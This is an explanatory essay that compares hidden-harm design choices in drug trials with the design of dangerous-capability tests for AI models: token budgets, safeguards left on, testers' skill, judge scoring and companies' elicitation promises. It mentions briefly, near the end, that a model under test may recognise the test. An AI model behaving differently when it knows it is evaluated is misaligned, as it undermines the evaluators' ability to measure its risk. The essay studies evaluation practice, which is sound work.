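Greater effort does not always make a test more realistic. AISI's simulated company networks are easier targets than real ones, partly because they lack security features. When Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded on one of them, AISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access. In a well-run company, an intruder's first mistake might set off an alarm. A test without defenders leaves this out and so can overstate the danger, just as a trial that forbade doctors to lower the dose or stop the drug would overstate the harm in ordinary care.

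Unlimited attempts can mislead in the same way. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that their model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws on a private computer can make that many attempts. One trying to stay hidden on a live network probably cannot, because each failed attempt risks discovery.

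Testers may also have more skill or money than the attackers they have in mind. The OpenAI researchers noted that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. Their result is a reasonable upper estimate for a well-funded group but too high for one untrained person, who would also have to do the laboratory work. VIGOR's double dose of rofecoxib made the low number of ulcers more convincing, and a model's failure is likewise more reassuring when it had more help than an attacker could give it than when it had less.

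AISI points out that high budgets become more accessible as token prices fall, so a test budget that most attackers can't afford this year may be ordinary in two years. This matters most for open-weight models, because a company cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

Scoring can overstate a model's danger as well as understate it. Jin and colleagues compared their automated judge with three human experts on a 100-point scale. The judge scored the usability of harmful answers about 18 points higher than the experts did, which makes the models look more dangerous, but it also scored the models' resistance to attack about 24 points higher, which makes them look safer. It ranked the answers in broadly the same order as the experts, so Jin and colleagues use its scores to compare models, not to measure absolute risk.

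### Whether companies promise to match real attackers

AI companies publish safety frameworks, policies that set out how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria for the organisation SaferAI. One criterion is whether the company explains why its elicitation is thorough enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. To score well, a company might commit to testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or one retrained for the task, and state how much computing power it will use.

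| Score for matching test effort to attackers | Companies |
|---|---|
| 90% | OpenAI |
| 75% | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| 50% | G42, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| 25% | Amazon |
| 0% | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The median is between 25% and 50%, which is better than the median of 18% for the frameworks as a whole. But five companies gave no argument that their testers would try as hard as an attacker. Even Anthropic and Microsoft, which acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, gave no quantities. Without a stated token budget, a reader cannot tell whether a planned test would stop at 2 million tokens or 50 million.

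Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written promises and did not check what the companies do, so a company with a vague policy may still test thoroughly. The gpt-oss study suggests that OpenAI's high score reflects its practice in at least one case. Scoring also involved judgement, and policies change. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its framework in February 2026, after the ratings appeared.

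Anthropic scored 100% for committing to regular retests, and OpenAI scored zero. No company scored above 50% for explaining how it allows for later improvements to a model, such as better scaffolds or further training. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, including the falling cost of elicitation, so under most frameworks a company would not notice when an attacker could afford as much elicitation as the test used.

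## The eight cases compared, and how to correct for the design

In the six drug cases and both kinds of AI test, a choice researchers made before counting changed the result or could have. In the table's two AI rows, "harm" means success at a dangerous task.

| Case | Design choice | Who or what it removed | What it changed | Reported openly? | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone | Entry limits on creatinine and potassium | People with severe kidney disease or high potassium | Risk difference; too few cases to judge the relative risk | Yes | Health records in Ontario and Tayside |
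| Sacubitril/valsartan | Run-ins on both drugs | People who could not tolerate either drug at full dose | Rates of stopping in both groups, and the comparison for patients thinking of switching | Yes, with a warning on the label | Run-in records; trials with a shorter run-in or none |
| Statins | Run-in on placebo, then on simvastatin | People with new muscle symptoms or poor adherence | No measurable change for muscle pain; myopathy rate slightly too low | Yes, except for people who gave no reason | Pooled trials with and without run-ins; trials in people who had given up statins |
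| Opioids | Randomised withdrawal | People whom the drug made ill or did not help | Risk difference and relative risk | Yes, without a specific warning | Open-label records; conventional trials |
| Rofecoxib and celecoxib | Another painkiller as comparator, at disputed doses | A placebo group, and aspirin users in VIGOR | Mainly the comparison | The design, yes; three heart attacks, no | A placebo trial of rofecoxib; placebo trials of celecoxib at higher doses |
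| Antipsychotics | High doses of haloperidol | Lower doses of haloperidol | Only the comparison | Dose reported in 49 of 51 trials | Analyses by dose; CATIE and CUtLASS |
| AI help in a laboratory | Novices, mid-2025 models, four hours' training | Trained people and newer models | Uplift, probably downwards | Yes | No published repeat with 2026 models |
| AI tests without participants | Token limits, safeguards left on, dropped runs | Long attempts, and help the model would give without safeguards | Success rate, usually downwards | Varies | Larger budgets at AISI; OpenAI's retrained model |

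How far a reader can correct a result depends on what the design changed. If a trial excluded only people at high background risk, and the drug multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, a doctor can apply the trial's relative risk to her own patients. For spironolactone, this would have given too low a figure. RALES recorded a relative risk of serious hyperkalaemia of about 1.4. In the later study of people with kidney disease, those not taking the drug were admitted to hospital for high potassium at a rate of 18.6 per 1,000 person-years. Multiplying the two gives a predicted rate of 26 among users, but the observed rate was 54.8. The upper end of the RALES confidence interval, 3.2, gives a predicted rate of about 60. The studies measured different outcomes (a blood reading in RALES, hospital admission in the later study), but the doctor would have needed the interval as well as the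 estimate to see that the risk could be this high.

The same correction fails in PARADIGM-HF and the hydrocodone trial because many of the missing people were those the drug had affected worst, so the recorded relative risk was probably too low as well. In the antipsychotic trials, the rate on the newer drug may need no correction, but the reader needs a better rate for haloperidol.

You can't tell from a trial's design alone why someone chose it. Novartis and the publicly funded Oxford investigators both gave candidates the drug before randomisation and dropped those who did badly. The potassium limit in RALES protected patients and also kept the recorded number of high-potassium cases low. The FDA lists excluding patients unlikely to tolerate the drug among the generally accepted ways to reduce variation between participants, along with uncontroversial steps such as training investigators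 to apply the entry rules. It adds that some of these methods leave too little information about older people and people with several illnesses, and it doubts that an unrelated illness always interferes with measuring a drug's effect.

The motive does not predict the size of the distortion either. The Oxford run-in made no measurable difference to muscle pain, and Merck's choice of naproxen as the comparison drug made its own drug look worse for the heart.

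### How often trials use run-ins, and what they report

Three reviews have counted run-ins, each in a different set of trials.

Laursen, Paludan-Müller and Hróbjartsson (2019), in *Randomized clinical trials with run-in periods*, read a random sample of trials published in 2014 until they had found 25 with a run-in. Collister, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Pre-randomization run-in periods in randomized controlled trials of chronic diseases*, searched four leading medical journals for trials of long-term drug treatment. The 2025 review *Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials* covered only trials that required good adherence during the run-in for entry.

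| | Laursen and colleagues | Collister and colleagues | 2025 adherence review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials examined | 470 | 262 reports, 2011–2016 | 34 |
| With a run-in | 25 (5%) | 48 reports (18.3%), from 42 trials analysed | All, by selection |
| Run-in on an active drug, with or without placebo | None on the drug under test | 26 of 42 | 15 of 34 |
| Share who left before randomisation | Median 16% (13 trials gave a figure) | Median 23% | 29% overall (15 trials gave a figure) |
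| Run-in shown in the diagram of patient numbers | Not counted | 28 of 42 | 7 of 12 |
| Company and other trials | 11% and 3% had a run-in | No difference | 33 of 34 had a company sponsor |

Active run-ins are probably the most likely to hide harm, and they seem to be rare in medical research overall. None of 470 trials had one, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.6%. But roughly one in ten of the long drug trials published in leading journals has one. These trials influence practice more than most, and the ones with run-ins were larger, with a median of 2,369 participants compared with 761 for those without. Run-ins were most common in diabetes (45% of trials) and cardiovascular disease (32%), and rare in cancer (5%).

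The two reviews that compared company trials with others disagree on whether company trials use run-ins more often. Laursen and colleagues based their 11% and 3% on only 25 run-in trials, and had to estimate how many of the remaining trials companies had helped to design. Their sample also included trials of non-drug treatments such as diet and surgery, which companies sponsor less often and where a run-in may be less useful. Collister and colleagues compared only long drug trials and found similar sponsorship in those with and without a run-in. The kind of trial may therefore explain much of the difference. The 2025 review doesn't resolve the disagreement because it had no comparison group of trials without run-ins.

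The evidence on reporting is more consistent, and it shows that reporting is poor. Laursen and colleagues checked whether each of 25 publications gave the number of people who left, their reasons and their characteristics. Twenty-three did not give all three, and in the other two nobody had left. About half did not give the number, and 72% did not give the reasons. In the 2025 review, none of the 34 trials published data on how well people took their tablets during the run-in, although all of them used this to decide who could continue.

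That decision was often imprecise too. The usual cutoff was 80% of tablets, and the median run-in lasted two weeks. Someone who takes 90% of her tablets in the long run, missing days at random, would fall below the cutoff in about one in six run-ins of that length. In eight of the trials, investigators could also use their own judgment.

Sources conflict even on the famous run-in of the Physicians' Health Study, the American aspirin trial. The FDA describes it as a placebo run-in, but Collister and colleagues say that the doctors took real aspirin and a placebo for beta-carotene, the other study drug. If they are right, the run-in could have removed doctors who bled on aspirin. That would lower the recorded bleeding, whereas better adherence tends to raise it.

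Laursen and colleagues cite reviews of trials in depression, weight loss and chronic pain in which run-ins did not seem to change how much the treatments helped. They suggest that too few people may have left during the run-ins to make a difference, or that the reviews were too small to find one. Neither these reviews nor the two comparisons, by Murphy and colleagues and by Hulshof and colleagues, settle whether run-ins affect recorded harm.

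Laursen and colleagues reject the defence that an active run-in copies good practice. Doctors usually watch new patients less closely than trial staff do, and most cannot reliably tell which patients miss doses. Also, the risk that matters to a patient begins when she starts the drug.

### Counting harm from the first dose

The cheapest remedy uses records that investigators already have. Let r be the share of people starting the drug who stop it during the run-in because of an adverse event, s the share who go on to randomisation, and d the share of those randomised to the drug who later stop for the same reason. The total for everyone who starts is:

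T = r + s × d

The formula gives the 15.5% estimate for sacubitril/valsartan and the 14% estimate for hydrocodone. If a trial does not report why people left the run-in, the formula can give only a range. Suppose that 77% of people complete an active run-in, the median in the Collister review, and that 10% of those randomised to the drug later stop because of an adverse event. T is then about 8% if nobody left the run-in because of an adverse event, and about 31% if everyone who left did so for that reason.

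This remedy has no control group, and some of the people in r would have fallen ill without the drug. T can also be too low, because it counts a person who left for another reason as someone the drug would never have harmed. The remedy works best for harms that appear quickly and rarely occur without the drug. It is weakest for common complaints such as muscle pain, though a placebo run-in beforehand, like the one in the Heart Protection Study, gives a rough comparison.

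### Randomising before the run-in

Randomising people before their first dose supplies a control group for measuring early harm. The ethmosin investigators did this, and their design called for then randomising the responders again to measure lasting benefit. The second randomisation is necessary because people who tolerate a drug differ from people who tolerate a placebo, so comparing those two groups directly would be unfair.

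This also reduces a problem with blinding. After an ordinary run-in, half the participants change treatment at randomisation, from placebo to the drug or the reverse, and can notice the difference. Laursen and colleagues found that this could have happened in six of their 25 trials.

A simpler version is to hold the run-in but also randomise the people who fail it. The Cholesterol Reduction in Seniors Program, a trial of the statin lovastatin, kept people who had missed tablets during a placebo run-in. They were much more likely to miss tablets later, but they were only about 15% of participants, so including them caused only a small underestimate of the drug's effect on cholesterol.

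Collister and colleagues also report how the power of the Physicians' Health Study would have changed without its run-in. If aspirin cut the risk of the outcome by 40%, power would have been 96% to 99%, compared with 98% with the run-in. If aspirin cut the risk by 30%, power could have fallen to 79%, assuming that the people who failed the run-in took very few tablets. A trial that expects a modest benefit therefore has a reason to use a run-in, because it would need more participants if it randomised everyone. Randomising early also means giving some sick people a placebo during the first weeks, or stopping treatment that already helps them, which could be dangerous in heart failure.

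### Admitting more of the people who will take the drug

Wider entry rules address the problem in RALES most directly, since a trial can measure harm in people with weak kidneys only if some of them take part. Sponsors worry that such people will dilute the main result. Under the FDA's enrichment guidance, investigators can admit a broad range of patients but plan in advance to base the main analysis on the group most likely to benefit. This preserves the power of the main analysis while still providing information, including on safety, from the other patients.

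Small numbers limit what this can show. If one in ten of the 1,663 people in RALES had had severe kidney disease, each group would have included about 83 of them. If 10% of those on spironolactone and 5% of those on placebo had developed dangerous potassium levels, the investigators would have seen about eight cases against four, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial could have detected a much larger increase, but only by letting the harm happen to people whose doctors had good reason to fear it.

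Hanlon and colleagues used the ratio of observed to expected serious adverse events. It can show whether wider entry rules brought in people about as ill as ordinary patients, but not whether the drug harmed them. Calculating it requires good hospital records from a comparable population, which may be hard to find because trials often recruit in dozens of countries.

### Testing people who could not take the drug

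SAMSON and StatinWISE tested statins in people who had given them up, and found that most of the symptoms also appeared on placebo. The FDA's guidance describes a similar trial with the opposite result. ACE inhibitors give some people a cough, and in 1997 Chan and colleagues recruited older people with high blood pressure who had a history of this cough. They gave each person lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, for up to eight weeks to check that the cough came back, then stopped the drug for four weeks to check that it went away. They then randomised 84 people to lisinopril, losartan (an ARB) or metolazone, which does not cause cough. On lisinopril, 97% coughed, compared with 18% on losartan and 21% on metolazone.

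The design needs far fewer patients. In the FDA's worked example, a trial in ordinary patients would need about 800 people to show that one drug causes cough in 5% and another in 1%, while a trial in people known to cough might need fewer than 20. But the 79-point difference in risk between lisinopril and losartan applies only to people already known to cough. In the FDA's example of ordinary patients, the difference is 4 points. A company that advertised the larger figure to everyone starting treatment would exaggerate the harm of the older drug, just as comparing a new drug with a high dose of haloperidol does.

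Investigators also have to give the old drug again to some participants, because a reaction does not always return. If they had switched everyone to losartan, they could not have known how many would have stopped coughing anyway. For the same reason, the FDA wants a comparison group that takes either a placebo or a drug that clearly lacks the side effect.

None of this is possible when the reaction is dangerous. Researchers could not ethically provoke angioedema again in a patient who had it on an ACE inhibitor, or raise someone's potassium back to the level that put them in hospital. For these harms, they have to rely on health records and registries, where doctors choose who takes the drug.

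### Fixing the comparator's dose in advance

When a protocol fixes the comparator's dose, or limits it to a narrow range, doctors in the trial cannot let doses drift upwards, as some did with haloperidol. But the chosen dose can still be wrong, as the 20 mg of haloperidol was in two early risperidone trials. The protocol should therefore also include evidence that the dose is fair, based on the approved range and any trials that have compared different doses.

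Testing the comparator at two doses would answer the objection better, but a trial with three equal groups needs 50% more people than one with two groups of the same size. Adding a second dose also does not help when regulators limit the dose, as they did for celecoxib in PRECISION.

The choice of patients also matters in non-inferiority trials. The FDA advises investigators to recruit people similar to those in earlier trials of the comparator. If the comparator works less well in the new participants than in the earlier ones, a weaker new drug can look as good as the comparator.

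### What regulators and guidelines ask for

The FDA's website still lists its enrichment guidance, *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Approval of Human Drugs* (2019), as final. The guidance is advice, and companies may use other methods that satisfy the law. The FDA asks sponsors to describe any filter in the protocol and the final report, to explain how it affects the interpretation of the results, and to note, for example, when only half the people screened passed. For carvedilol, it says the label would need to describe the results of the screening period. The agency may also ask for studies in a broader population after approval. Following these requests would fix most of the poor reporting in the three reviews, but the guidance is mainly about showing that drugs work, and on safety it says little more than that sponsors can use similar strategies.

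In December 2025 the FDA revised its 2020 guidance on who may enter trials. The new version, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), recommends enrolling people with failing organs, other illnesses, disabilities or very high or low weight, so that participants resemble the patients likely to take the drug. A summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025), adds that sponsors should not automatically exclude older people or people on several medicines, and should consider dropping or loosening the strict entry rules of mid-stage trials before starting the large late-stage ones.

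The same summary notes that the FDA does not address what an enriched population means for the analysis of safety. Nor does it explain how to tell a real difference between groups of patients from a chance one, which is the problem in the example of eight cases against four. One of its suggestions, that sponsors may enrol high-risk patients at clinics with special expertise in treating them, could bring back the gap between trials and practice. This protects the participants, but those clinics will probably catch a rising potassium level sooner than an ordinary practice would, so the trial could still record too little harm even with the right patients.

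The FDA finalized three more specific guidances for cancer trials in July 2026, on performance status, laboratory values and washout periods, the time patients must spend off earlier treatment (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Finalizes Three Guidances to Broaden Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility*, 2026). RAPS, a professional society for people in drug regulation, quotes the agency's reasoning that an abnormal blood test may come from the cancer, or from another illness that does not make it unsafe to take part. That reasoning would not have justified removing the potassium limit in RALES, because the drug being tested was known to raise potassium.

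ICH's *Good Clinical Practice* standard, revised in 2025, now calls for protocols to include ways to monitor whether participants take their treatment. Under ICH's 2020 addendum on estimands, sponsors should define exactly which treatment effect a trial will estimate. *Guideline for the Measurement, Analysis and Reporting of Medication Adherence* (Davies, Vrijens and colleagues, 2026) excludes run-ins from its scope because it deals with events after randomisation. That scope seems too narrow, because the definition of an effect has to include the population it applies to, and a run-in changes the population.

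A third ICH guideline, E19, lets sponsors collect less safety information in some late-stage trials if earlier research has documented the drug's common adverse events well, according to FDA slides. This saves money and would be reasonable for a statin now, but not for a drug whose common harms investigators had counted only after an active run-in.

The 2026 MARMAR guideline, by Davies and colleagues, is the first written specifically for run-ins. They surveyed 49 specialists in 17 countries and arrived at 20 items, nine on methods and 11 on reporting. Investigators should state how many people entered the run-in, how many left and why, and whether those who left differed from those who stayed. In an invented example, 371 people enter, 31 leave because of adverse events and 253 go on to the main trial. If the run-in used the drug under test, a reader could put these numbers into the formula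 for T, and a later stopping rate of 6% would give a total of about 12%.

But MARMAR is voluntary and concerns adherence. Its items do not include a list of the adverse events people had during the run-in, and people who felt ill but stayed would not appear in the count of those who left.

CONSORT, the checklist that many journals expect authors to follow when they report a randomised trial, has more influence. Davies and colleagues write that it does not mention run-ins, but they cite the 2010 version, which applied when the trials in the three reviews were published. Their remark may not apply to the 2025 revision that replaced it.

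### The counterparts in AI testing

Testers can easily apply most of these remedies to AI models. They can publish the token budget, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on, which is the closest match to stating a drug's dose. A published budget goes out of date as tokens get cheaper, so testers have to repeat the test or say when its result expires.

Testers can also run the procedure on a positive control, though this helps less if the model under test recognises the test and the control does not.

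Companies can also specify the kind of attacker they are concerned about and match their testing effort to that attacker's skill and money, as OpenAI's researchers did for gpt-oss. This is like choosing trial participants who resemble the patients. But nobody has records of real attackers as complete as the Welsh hospital data, so the match depends on judgement.

Outside testers can check that judgement if the company gives them full access, including a version of the model without refusals or filters and the best tools its own staff use. The academic researchers who analysed PRECISION for Pfizer had a similar role. Outsiders who can test only the public version are like trial researchers limited to the dose the company chose. Testing time is also limited, because companies usually plan to release a model soon after finishing it.
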